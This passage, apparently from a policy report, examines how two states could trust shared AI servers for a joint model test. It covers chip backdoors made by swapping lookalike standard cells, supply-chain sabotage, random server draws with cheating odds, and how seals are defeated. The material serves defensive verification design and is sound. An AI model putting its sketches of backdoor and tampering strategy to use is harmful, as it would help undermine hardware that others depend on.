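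They also found that a cleverer saboteur could have beaten both methods. Every set of standard cells they studied included cells that looked the same, or nearly the same, but had different functions. The 28 nm set was the worst, with five pairs that their method could not tell apart. In some of these pairs, one cell passes a signal unchanged and the other inverts it, so swapping them would reverse the output.

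To show what this makes possible, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor. In the 28 nm version, swapping two cells was enough to make the processor treat all software as having the highest level of privilege. They never manufactured it, and they acknowledge that this crude version would become noticeable once a program tried something it should not be allowed to do. A backdoor that waited for a secret trigger would need more swaps. Still, an examiner would have to find two swapped cells among a million or more, and in this case the photographs would show no difference.

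The designer can fix this by avoiding the nine cell types in the indistinguishable 28 nm pairs. Doing so increased the chip's area by 0.013%, with similarly tiny penalties in speed and power. Any swaps that remained possible would then be visible. But the vendor has to do this before it makes the chips, so it can't help with servers already in stock. More expensive microscopy that reveals differences in the silicon's doping might also distinguish some of the lookalike cells.

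Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on chips as advanced as current AI accelerators. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they are extrapolating from four older processes. B should probably treat a clean result from its laboratory as good evidence against clumsy additions, but weak evidence against a careful change by someone who knew how B would inspect the chip.

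### Exploding pagers and suspect chips

In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, exploded within a short time of each other. Israel had arranged for explosives to be put in the pagers before Hezbollah bought them, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation. Guarding every crate from the moment of purchase would not have protected Hezbollah's members, because the explosives were already inside.

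The pagers were easier to sabotage than a vendor's stock in one respect, because the saboteurs knew who the customer was and could prepare a batch for it. A jointly drawn server comes from stock that could have gone to any customer. But the case shows that a state will corrupt a product at its source when the target is valuable enough, and B's test questions or A's weights might well be that valuable.

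The dispute over the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA sold in China, is different because nobody has publicly shown that anything is wrong with the chip. On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting proof, and some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

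An NVIDIA spokesperson denied that the company's chips have backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to CTV News. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that its chips should not have such features. The denial may well be true, but it is hard to see what proof NVIDIA could have submitted that would satisfy a suspicious government, given how little anyone can check in a finished chip.

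More than a year later, Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself. The American semiconductor industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA staff privately told him the company could do it. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

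The bill was not law by early December 2026. Congress was then close to a broader restriction. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would stop sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. No public evidence of a backdoor in the H20 seems to have appeared in the meantime, but the suspicion remains, and a law requiring chips to report their location would give it a firmer basis.

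### A vendor that answers to one state

If the vendor is subject to A's laws, its assurances give B little evidence, because a vendor acting under a secret order would give the same ones. B has other reasons to think the stock is sound. The vendor probably sells the same servers to A's own banks and laboratories, so a flaw in every unit would expose them too if B's agencies found it. The vendor would also lose many foreign customers if a backdoor were proven.

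These are decent arguments against a flaw in the whole stock. They are much weaker against a flaw in a few servers, and against a stolen key, which the vendor's managers might not know about. The incentives also change if A considers a particular test important enough to risk the vendor's reputation.

A public legal requirement is less of a threat than a secret one. If A's law required every accelerator to signal its location, B would know about the function and could insist on keeping the chips off any network that could carry the signal. B could not plan as specifically for a function it did not know about.

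A also has doubts, since the vendor may not make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the fabrication of leading chips, for instance, so the United States would worry about a Chinese agent there even if it trusted NVIDIA completely. But A can usually demand the vendor's records and question its staff, while B has to ask A for such access and may be refused.

A and B can therefore agree on every entry in the custody record and still disagree about whether the servers were sound before custody began. If A starts out 98% confident in the vendor's stock and B starts out 70% confident, perfect custody leaves that gap unchanged. Their disagreement matters most when A's model passes the test, because the test was meant to convince B.

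### Starting custody earlier

One response is to begin custody before the servers reach the warehouse. Baker and colleagues discuss following random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, but they aim to detect hidden data centres, and a record of where chips are does not necessarily show that they are sound. To establish that, observers would have to watch what workers do to the chips.

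The board assembly line is the most practical earlier point to begin custody. Observers from both states could watch workers fit the components and load the firmware, and could then seal the finished servers. This would guard against added parts and doctored power supplies, which are hard to catch by examining a sample. It would also remove the months in storage when A's agencies have the easiest access. The chips would still arrive finished from elsewhere.

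Starting custody at the foundry would also cover fabrication, and perhaps the creation of the chips' secret keys, but would be far harder to arrange. Making an advanced chip takes months, and the production methods are among the most closely guarded secrets in the industry. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from the companies and their home states unless someone develops a way to verify production without revealing those secrets. Observers would also need to understand the production process, since a swapped cell looks like ordinary production.

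Even if custody begins at manufacture, the chip's design comes first. The states can easily keep custody of the design file by recording its hash. The hash would reveal any later change, but it would not show that the file was free of backdoors when they recorded it. Starting custody earlier removes some opportunities for tampering, but the states would still not know whether what they started with was sound until they reached a design that both had been able to study. Harack and colleagues conclude that mutual verification of advanced chips would probably require building them together. The alternative is a simpler chip that inspectors can check after manufacture, though it would probably run AI models more slowly.

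If custody starts on the assembly line, the observers' presence reveals which servers are for the joint test, and so which ones a saboteur should alter. Servers from ordinary stock are harder to target, especially if the vendor built them before the states announced the test. To be confident of reaching the sixteen servers at the site, a saboteur would have had to alter a large share of the 400 without knowing that the test would happen.

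For a first attempt, existing stock is therefore probably the better choice, and it is already available. For later batches, the states could add observers at board assembly, provided that the line made many more servers than they needed. Either way, B would still be exposed to flaws in the common design and to stolen keys. Its protection against a few doctored servers would depend on A being unable to predict or influence which servers the states draw.

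## Choosing the servers jointly and at random

Suppose A's agents altered some of the 400 servers in the vendor's warehouse before anyone knew where each one would go. If the states then choose at random which servers to install and which to take apart, A cannot steer the altered ones towards the test site and away from B's laboratory.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes the same idea for radiation detectors. The host presents several identical copies, and the inspectors pick one to use and another to examine at home, with as much time and equipment as they like. According to the paper, examining one copy is equivalent to examining the other if the two remain identical. But a host that cheats may alter only some of the copies, so the two that the inspectors pick may differ. Similarly, Lindell (2015) points out in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based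 Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* that, in a cryptographic version of the method, checking a random subset does not guarantee that the rest are correct. B's examinations therefore have only some probability of finding an altered server, which depends on how many servers A altered and how many B examines.

MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection doesn't solve every problem. It gives inspectors more time and better access, but they must then track two sets of equipment. B would have to guard its own eight servers as carefully as the sixteen for the test site. Otherwise, A could replace an altered server with a clean one on the way to B's laboratory, and B would find nothing wrong.

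### Seals in a clear plastic bag

The inspectors' one concession on equipment in the 2010 UK–Norway exercise came after Luvania argued that both sides needed to trust it. The teams agreed to try random selection on the seals for the weapon container, and it went like this:

1. Torland offered a selection of seals, of a type both sides had agreed on, that had not yet been inside the high-security area.
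2. The inspectors picked two sets at random.
3. They took one set off site and analysed it destructively.
4. The other set went into a clear plastic bag. Torland's staff held the bag, and the inspectors were supposed to keep it in sight at all times.
5. In the storage building, Torland's staff fixed the seals to the container and photographed them. An inspector then approached to check them by hand.

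The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the seals at times between selection and sealing. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the escorts found the sealing hard to manage, even though Torland had added escorts in the building. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012) says random selection "went some way to compensate" for the host's control of the supply, but calls the handling of equipment movements unsatisfactory.

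A short gap would have been enough to swap the seals in the bag, and the destructive analysis would then not have been evidence about the seals actually used. The two teams were also carrying a small bag across one site in one day, whereas sixteen crated servers have much further to go and nobody can see into them. In their 2015 review, Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that equipment needs protection at every stage of deployment, operation and retrieval.

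The inspectors made the choice alone, which was reasonable because only the host could have rigged the seals. For servers, both states need to take part in the draw, because if B has an agent in the factory and chooses the servers by itself, it can pick the ones its agent altered.

The UK–Norway information barrier used a related method. Its electronics came in modules, and before a measurement the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, then check the removed one for alterations. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, inspectors could also check every module after use except the one that processed the data.

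Modules would make sampling servers cheaper too, since B could draw extra power supplies or network cards instead of whole machines. But swapping a part would mean opening a server, which creates an opportunity to tamper. After the test, B could hardly take home an accelerator or memory module that had held A's weights. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives the general rule that inspectors can draw samples at any stage until the equipment has measured something sensitive.

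### A draw that neither state can steer

The states could draw numbered balls from a drum, but each would then have to trust the drum. A procedure called commit-and-reveal needs only arithmetic:

1. The states agree on a list that numbers the servers from 0 to 399.
2. Each state secretly picks a number in that range at random.
3. Each publishes a hash of its number together with a long random string. This commits the state to its number, because a different number would give a different hash. (Without the string, the other state could hash all 400 numbers and see which one matched.)
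4. Once both hashes are public, each state reveals its number and string, and the other checks them against the hash.
5. They add the two numbers and subtract 400 if the sum is 400 or more. The result is the server they have drawn.

If A picked 137 and B picked 305, the sum is 442 and they draw server 42.

The draw is fair as long as one state is honest. If A picks its number with the servers it altered in mind, B's random number still moves the result a random distance around the list, so all 400 servers are equally likely to be chosen. To steer the draw, A would need to know B's number before committing to its own, and the hash hides B's number until then.

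B could still bias the draw by copying A's hash, publishing it as its own, waiting for A to reveal its number, and then revealing the same number. The sum would always be twice A's number, so the draw would never pick an odd-numbered server. The states can prevent this if each includes its own name in what it hashes.

To choose the 36 servers in the example, the states could repeat the procedure 36 times, skipping any server already drawn. It would be simpler to commit to long random strings once, combine them, and feed the result to a public program that shuffles the whole list. Each server's place on the shuffled list would determine whether it went to the site, to one of the laboratories or into reserve.

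### Quitting after seeing the result

The state that reveals its string last can work out the result before the other does. If B reveals first, A can compute the shuffled list and see where its altered servers have landed. If one is in B's share, A can report a technical fault and ask to start again. Cryptographers expect this behaviour. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, sets out the standard definition of security, in which the cheating party receives its result first and then decides whether the honest party gets one.

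A would benefit greatly from being able to quit without a penalty. If its plan has a 39% chance of working in one draw (calculated below), one penalty-free redraw raises the chance to about 63%. Unlimited redraws would make success nearly certain, and A would never have to let B examine an altered server.

The states could agree that refusing to reveal a string counts as a breach, with the same consequences as an altered server. They could also make refusal pointless by giving a neutral state sealed copies of both strings after publishing the hashes. If A refused to reveal its string, the neutral state would open A's copy, check it against the hash and complete the draw. A dishonest neutral state could tell A the result early, but could not change it. The lowest-tech option is to put both strings in envelopes on one table and open them together in front of everyone. If the states reveal in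 turn, A should probably go first, since it had the better opportunity to alter the stock.

### The odds of getting away with it

Let N be the number of servers in the stock, k the number that someone has altered, and n the number the states draw for some purpose. The chance that the draw misses every altered server is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

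Suppose 17 of the 400 servers are altered. The chance that none of the sixteen installed servers is altered is C(383, 16) / C(400, 16), or about 49%, so the chance that at least one is altered is about 51%. The two laboratories also receive sixteen servers between them, so they have the same chance of getting at least one altered server.

To succeed, a cheater must get an altered server installed at the site and keep every altered server out of the laboratories. The chance that the laboratories get none is 49.2%. This includes the C(383, 32) / C(400, 32), or 23.5%, chance that the site gets none either. Subtracting that leaves the cheater a 25.7% chance of success.

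That figure assumes that both laboratories report what they find. If A altered the servers, A's laboratory will say nothing, and B can rely only on its own eight. A can then risk altering more servers. Its best choice is 26, which gives it a 39% chance of success.

To see how the odds depend on the number of examinations, let r be the number of examined servers per installed server, multiplied by the chance that an examination spots an alteration. Suppose the stock is much larger than the draw, and A alters enough servers that it expects λ of them to be installed, on average. The chance that at least one is installed is about 1 − e^(−λ). The chance that B spots none is about e^(−rλ). A's chance of success is the product:

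(1 − e^(−λ)) × e^(−rλ).

A faces a trade-off, because altering more servers increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is largest when e^(−λ) = r/(r + 1), which gives A a best chance of

(r/(r + 1))^r / (r + 1).

This comes to 25%, 15% and 11% for r = 1, 2 and 3. The table compares these percentages with exact figures for a stock of 400 and sixteen installed servers, assuming that B recognizes every altered server it examines.

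| Servers B examines | r | A's best number to alter | A's chance of success | Large-stock formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 26 | 39% | 38% |
| 16 | 1 | 16 or 17 | 26% | 25% |
| 32 | 2 | 10 | 16% | 15% |
| 48 | 3 | 7 | 11% | 11% |

These odds are not very good for B, but reducing A's chance to 1% would take an r of about 36, which means examining 576 servers, more than the whole stock. If B's laboratory recognizes only half of the alterations it encounters, its eight servers count as four, and A's best chance rises to about 53%.

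Installing fewer servers is a cheaper way to raise r. If the states installed a single server and B still examined eight, r would be 8 and A's best chance would fall to about 4%. A single server may be too small to run a large model at a useful speed, but it could work well for a smaller one.

B also has to finish its examinations before it loads its questions. Otherwise it may find an alteration only after the questions have leaked. Careful examination is slow, so the sixteen servers might have to sit under guard for months, which gives A more time to tamper with them.

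### One altered server, many tests

A cautious cheater might alter just one server in 400. That server would have only a 4% chance of being installed, but also only a 2% chance of being caught among B's eight. In the remaining 94% of cases it is neither installed nor caught, and A can try again when the states draw servers for another test.

If A does this every time, it is twice as likely to succeed first as to be caught first. The wait would average about 17 draws, so this matters little for a one-off test, but it would matter for a standing agreement under which the states tested every major new model. B could respond by examining more servers per draw. It could also reuse the same sixteen servers for many tests, but it would then have to guard them between tests.

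### What cryptographers do with the same idea

Cryptographers call this procedure cut-and-choose, after the way two children share a cake. One party prepares many scrambled copies of a program that computes on both parties' private data. The other party opens a random selection to check and uses the rest. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses the same formula as for servers to calculate the chance that bad copies escape the check.

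Cryptographers get much better odds, though. In a well-known protocol that Zhu and colleagues discuss, the user runs many copies and takes the majority answer, so a cheater has to corrupt at least half of the copies that go into use. With 128 copies, the cheater's chance is about one in a trillion. In some newer protocols, the user needs only one correct copy to get the right answer. With leaks, by contrast, a single bad server can be enough to expose the questions. The states could guard against falsified results by running the same questions on several servers and taking the majority answer, but this would not stop a leak.

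The states could more usefully copy another idea from Zhu and colleagues and hide the number of checks until the other party can no longer change what it prepared. If A expects B to examine eight servers, A will alter 26. If B then announces that it will examine 32, A's chance of success falls from 39% to about 7%. If A had known that B would examine 32, it would have altered ten and had a 16% chance. B would need enough money to examine the larger number, and an agreement that let it choose the number after the states had fixed the list of servers.

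### Random choice in warhead verification

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston apply this kind of reasoning to nuclear warheads and explain it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals still match.

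If Alice rigs one pair, it has a one in ten chance of being the pair that Bob leaves unchecked. She would do worse if Bob drew his ten pairs from a stock of thousands, because she would have to rig many pairs for one to have much chance of being drawn. Her best plan, rigging a tenth of the stock, would work only about 4% of the time. The server draw has the same advantage, because most of the 400 servers are neither installed nor examined.

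For real warheads, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaces the buckets with neutron detectors. The host secretly preloads each detector with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead onto the detector, the image fills in the negative and leaves a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design. A host with a dummy warhead would need to pair it with a dummy's negative, but the inspector decides at random which detector goes with which object after the host has prepared them. With two objects, Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

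Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a simple version, using blocks of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. Their protocol also lets the inspector choose which detectors to use and take the others home to check their calibration. The states would split the servers in the same way, using some and examining the others. With ten objects, and a 10% chance that a mismatched pair passes the test, a cheating host would escape detection at most 19% of the time. Philippe and colleagues think this may be enough to deter cheating.

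They can also make that figure as low as they like by repeating the measurement, because a cheating host has to escape detection in every round. In the server case, repetition works against B, because A needs only one success to get the questions. The warhead protocol also benefits from detectors that contain no electronics to tamper with.

### Would being caught deter a state?

Aumann and Lindell propose judging a protocol by how often it catches cheaters rather than how often it prevents cheating. They argue that many parties in political and diplomatic settings will cheat if they can get away with it, but can't accept the embarrassment of being caught. They call the minimum chance of catching a cheater the deterrence factor, which in their protocol is one half with two copies and nine tenths with ten.

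If A alters 26 servers, B's eight will include at least one of them about 42% of the time. That risk may well deter A from routine espionage, but it seems less likely to deter A if the test could force it to withdraw its best model.

Deterrence also requires that B can prove what it found. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocol accuse a party only if that party cheated, and the server draw has no such guarantee. B opens its eight servers in its own laboratory, so A can claim that B planted the evidence. B might even plant it, to avoid a test that A's model would pass.

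A finding would be more convincing if B could not easily have planted the alteration itself. B could add a component to a circuit board in an afternoon, but would struggle to manufacture a leading accelerator with a few swapped cells. To guard against easily planted alterations, the states could together open the servers, photograph the boards and read out the firmware before B took the parts away for tests it wanted to keep private. A neutral state could also hold one or two servers from the same draw for use in a dispute.

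### Where random selection gives little protection

A random draw can't help B if someone has altered the whole stock, because B must then be able to recognize the alteration. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) raised the same problem with the warhead protocol in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. Their panel at Sandia National Laboratories considered the inspector's late choice one of the protocol's most important features. But they also pointed out that if the host presented only identical objects, all of the objects might be equivalent to an empty container.

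Random selection also does nothing against an alteration that the examination can't detect, such as a lookalike cell or a copied signing key. In that case r is zero in the formula, and A's best plan is to alter everything. Even when B can detect some alterations, the formula can overstate B's chance of finding one, because it treats the examinations as independent. A laboratory that misses a swapped cell in one chip will probably miss it in all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B's methods can't detect the kind of alteration A has chosen. A can then alter the whole stock and succeed half the time, even if B examines a hundred servers.

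Testing the drawn servers' performance would not close this gap. Tolk warns that performance tests do not detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during testing and falsely in use.

The draw therefore defends well against one kind of attack, in which someone alters a minority of the servers in a way that B's laboratory can recognize. Such alterations include most additions to circuit boards and many changes to firmware. The draw also forces a serious cheater towards flaws in the common design, which are harder to plant and which B's experts can study for as long as they like.

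### Deciding what counts as the stock

If A or the vendor writes the list of servers for the draw, it could consist of 400 servers that A has prepared, and choosing among them at random would not protect B. B should want the list defined in a way that A could not have known in advance, such as every server of a given model in the vendor's warehouses on a date that B names at short notice.

Philippe and colleagues similarly suggest taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile or aircraft that the inspector picks, since a state is unlikely to arm its own forces with dummies. The equivalent for servers would be to include crates already packed for ordinary customers, perhaps among them A's own banks and ministries.

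A bigger stock hardly changes the odds if A alters the same share of it. When sixteen servers are examined, altering 17 servers in 400 gives A a 26% chance, and altering 170 in 4,000 gives it 25%. But with the larger stock, A's agents would have to alter ten times as many servers without anyone noticing, and most of the altered servers would go to other customers. B could also buy some of the undrawn servers later and examine them. Finding an altered one after the test would be too late to protect B's questions, but the risk of discovery might still deter A.

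The servers on the list should also be as alike as possible. Tolk recommends buying critical parts from a single production lot where practical, because this simplifies inspection. With servers from several lots, B's examiners could waste weeks investigating a component that a supplier had substituted for ordinary reasons. A cheater could also use the mix of lots to explain away any differences the examiners find. It is easier to corrupt all the servers if they come from a single lot, but every sample would then contain the flaw.

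Finally, the states have to fix the list before the draw and make sure nobody can change which machine each number refers to. If A can move the label for server 42 to a different machine after the draw, it can choose which machine is selected.

### Buying without notice

Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which the parties purchase hardware and software anonymously so that an adversary cannot tamper with the items meant for them. He includes compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, in these purchases, and suggests buying enough processors and memory chips at once to last through the whole inspection regime.

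Buying AI servers secretly would be hard for B. Few companies sell them, and an unknown buyer asking for dozens would attract attention. Export rules may forbid the sale if B is the real customer. And if B did buy servers through a front company, A would have no reason to trust the servers. Under Brotz's rule about sole control, they would count as B's equipment.

A joint purchase without notice is more realistic. The states would agree on the procedure in advance, but the vendor would learn the date and the warehouse only when both delegations arrived to make the draw. A would still know that a test was coming and could alter a small share of the vendor's output for months beforehand. This would be costly and risky for A. Drawing from servers built before the negotiations began would avoid much of the problem.

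Anonymous purchase seems better suited to obtaining reference copies. B could quietly buy two or three servers of the same model, perhaps in a third country, and never offer them for installation. Tolk describes comparing equipment with such a "golden copy" from a trusted channel. If A had altered all 400 servers in the stock, but not those it sold to everyone else, B's eight would differ from its reference copies, as long as B could detect the alteration. Comparing the eight only with one another would not reveal the alteration.

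Nobody appears to have tried any of this on a realistic scale. MacArthur and colleagues wrote in 2012 that people often invoke random selection but that its operational practicalities "are not well understood", and they wanted more study of how much confidence it provides for its cost. The states could start cheaply by rehearsing with 400 ordinary office computers. One team would alter as many as it liked, and the other would try to detect the alterations with eight examinations.

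## Tags, seals and enclosures for crated servers

Once the draw has picked server 42, the states must be able to recognize it at the site and tell whether anyone got inside it on the way. They need three kinds of device. A tag identifies one particular item. A seal shows whether someone has opened a lid or door. A tamper-indicating enclosure shows whether someone got in through a wall.

Tags, seals and enclosures each leave a gap that the others have to fill. A seal on a crate's lid doesn't show whether someone has cut a hole in the back, and an intruder can replace an untagged seal with a new one of the same type. For that reason, *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British research, says that seals generally need tags of their own.

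None of these devices keeps anyone out. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains that a lock delays an intruder and an alarm summons help, but a seal only leaves evidence for a later inspection. That could be enough for B if it finds the evidence before loading its test questions.

### How the main kinds work

A server already has a serial number and probably a barcode, but these are poor tags. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, warns that barcodes and radio labels rarely help much in detecting tampering because they are generally easy to move or fake. According to Anderson and colleagues, British researchers thought a skilful counterfeiter could copy any commercial tag, so they turned to random patterns that even the maker could not repeat. To make such a pattern, an inspector mixes small particles into clear adhesive, lets it set on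 the item and photographs it. Every particle should be in the same place in a later photograph.

A reflective particle tag contains shiny flakes that each glint only at certain angles. The inspector lights the tag from several directions, and a flat printed copy would not reproduce the resulting pattern. An ultrasonic intrinsic tag adds nothing to the item. A probe sends sound into the material and records echoes from its internal irregularities, which differ from piece to piece. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that American and British specialists compared both kinds at a 2006 workshop. The ultrasonic kind probably suits a solid metal part better than a crowded circuit board.

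Many high-security seals are loops of optical fibre that pass through a crate's latch. In the passive version, the inspector photographs the end of the fibre bundle, which looks different if someone has cut or replaced the bundle. The active version sends pulses of light around the loop and registers a break if they don't arrive.

Enclosures extend the same idea to a whole wall. Britain's AWE began work on plastic or fabric walls containing a network of optical fibres. A breach would probably change the light coming out of the fibres, even if the intruder repaired the hole. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues called this promising, but AWE was not yet sure it had found the best design. American and British teams had used enclosures to protect monitoring equipment in their 2011 exercise, and afterwards listed them for further development.

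Radio waves can also detect intrusion into a server's case. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes antennas inside a metal case that constantly measure how radio signals travel between them. An object entering the case changes the signal. In a ten-day test on a running server, the system reliably detected a needle one millimetre thick inserted four centimetres into the case.

A server's own fans also disturb the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) addresses this with a panel that changes how the radio waves reflect inside the case. A crated server is switched off, so its fans would not be running, but jolts on the road might shift the contents enough to cause false alarms. The antennas should go inside the crate but outside the server, since neither state would want a radio transmitter in a machine that will hold its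 secrets.

### Luvania's glitter

In the 2009 UK–Norway exercise, Torland supplied the seals, so the Luvanian inspectors needed a way to tell whether Torland had swapped any. They used ordinary glitter:

1. Shortly before use, the inspectors stuck glitter in adhesive onto each seal. They did this in their own workroom, outside the high-security area.
2. Torland's staff fixed the seals to the containers and to the inside of the dismantlement rooms.
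3. The teams photographed the glitter, and photographed it again when they wanted to check a seal.
4. Back in the workroom, the inspectors used their own software to blink between the old and new pictures, showing them alternately in the same position. A matching pattern stays still, while a particle that has moved seems to jump.

Norway and the United Kingdom found blinking very effective, although people disagreed about relying on human judgement, and the two countries suggested automating it. But in AWE's later experiments, Anderson and colleagues report, people compared the patterns better than computers did, partly because changes in lighting could confuse the software. A frame that holds the camera in the same position each time would help both people and software, and the American and British teams found such alignment tools useful in 2008.

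The seals caused more trouble than the glitter. Some peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors could barely seal some vehicles and had trouble photographing seals in awkward places. There were so many seals that applying and checking them took a great deal of time. The inspectors also felt that they had rushed in, and should have considered how Torland might cheat before deciding where the seals should go.

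Most of these problems came from sealing buildings and vehicles that weren't designed to be sealed. A crate is easier because the states can design it for sealing, with one lid and a flat, bare metal plate where each seal goes. If every server travels in a sealed crate, the states also don't have to rely on sealing the lorry.

### Seals defeated in under a minute

Seals have performed poorly in tests. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that spent years defeating them, which means removing a seal and then restoring or replacing it without detection. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, an early Los Alamos study, covered 79 seals, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. The researchers defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods.

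By 2006 the team had closely studied 244 designs, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards, and had defeated every one. Johnston gives these figures:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each later attack on the same kind | 62 cents | 5 cents |

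Each extra dollar spent per seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged. The group, called the Vulnerability Assessment Team, later worked at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It lists widely used fibre-optic and electronic seals among those it has defeated, so more sophisticated designs are not an easy solution.

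These times slightly understate the effort required, since the attackers often took much longer to become proficient. But a state would have time to practise too. The figures are also twenty years old and reflect how people used seals then.

Inspectors may also miss tampering that has left traces. In a small test at a conference on seals, Johnston asked 72 tamper-detection experts to say which food and drug packages an undergraduate had tampered with. They did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is much cruder than a safeguards seal, so the test is better evidence about inspectors than about seals.

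New Jersey's voting machines show how seals can fare in ordinary use. In Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), the computer scientist Andrew Appel describes the state's attempts to choose seals and procedures as chaotic. He says that inspectors need long training on each kind of seal, and that untrained ones will easily miss a replaced seal. He also objects that election officials inspect the seals, when the losing candidates and the public are the ones who need convincing, and that a corrupt official could hire incompetent inspectors on purpose.

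Appel and Johnston both testified about the seals in a lawsuit over the machines. According to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's opinion in *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J Christie* (2013), the state said it had since trained 143 county election staff and begun tracking every machine and its seals by computer. The court also accepted that a real attacker was unlikely to repeat Appel's successful hack of a machine, which had taken a team of experts with a month's access. That may be a reasonable assumption for a polling place, but it would be a bad one for an intelligence service, which can buy the same seals and server model and practise for as long as it likes. However, the service may get only a few minutes with the crate itself.

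### What careful use recovers

Johnston thinks a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. About 60% of his team's attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. Many of these countermeasures change the procedure rather than the seal, for example by giving inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking. Argonne National Laboratory likewise lists procedures and better-trained users among countermeasures that are "very effective, when implemented".

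This is fairly persuasive because it comes from people whose job is to defeat seals. Still, a countermeasure to one attack may not stop another, and Johnston expects that every seal will always be beatable.

His team also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret number and erases it when someone opens the container. The owner later checks that the number is still there. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a fresh seal. An intruder has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing a four-byte number, but a state would need to test separately how hard it is to get past the sensor. Inspectors have to report the number, which proves that they checked the seal. One electronic prototype cost less than eight dollars in parts.

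Short exposure also helps. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the 2009 seals might be adequate for a short time, but that a host with a state's resources could exploit any weakness over a longer period. They also found multiple layers of protection particularly important. Even if an intruder needs only 43 seconds to defeat a seal, opening the server, altering it and closing everything again should take much longer, and escorts are more likely to notice a longer absence.

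The wait at the site is harder to secure, because the sixteen crates may have to stay closed for months while B examines its eight servers. Seals that are adequate for a journey of a few days should not be the only protection for that long. The states could check the seals every day and replace them every week or two, with both present.

### Sealing the 36 servers

For the invented example with 400 servers, a workable scheme might go like this:

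1. The states draw 36 servers but do not yet decide which will go to the site, to the laboratories or into reserve.
2. Staff from both states open each server together in the warehouse. They put a particle tag on each major board, close the server and put another across the seam of its lid, so that the chassis tag also acts as a seal. Both states add particles to the adhesive, so neither controls the pattern.
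3. Each state photographs every tag with its own camera, using a shared frame that fixes the angle and lighting.
4. They put each server in a crate with optical fibres or radio antennas in its walls and record the enclosure's normal response.
5. Each state closes the lid with its own seal, of a different type from the other's, and adds its own glitter. Both photograph the two seals.
6. Each state keeps a full set of images and enclosure readings, and both sign a list of the files' hashes so that neither can change its set later.
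7. A second random draw decides where each crate goes.

The second draw protects against tampering during the tagging. If A's technician altered one server while B's staff were looking elsewhere, that server would have a 16 in 36 chance of going to the site and an 8 in 36 chance of going to B's laboratory.

All 36 servers get the same treatment, including the ones that the laboratories will take apart. With four major boards per server, the scheme needs 180 tags and 72 crate seals. At an hour per server, one joint team would take four or five working days. Power supplies need tags too, because they can often be removed from the back without opening the lid.

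| Layer | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tag across the chassis lid | A different server, or an opened lid | Firmware changed through an external port |
| Tag on each major board | A different board | A part added to the original board |
| Crate enclosure | A hole or a removed panel | Anything done before the crate closed |
| A's seal | Opening by B or an outsider | Opening by A |
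| B's seal | Opening by A or an outsider | Opening by B |
| Reference images | A substitute tag or seal | Tampering that leaves the patterns intact |

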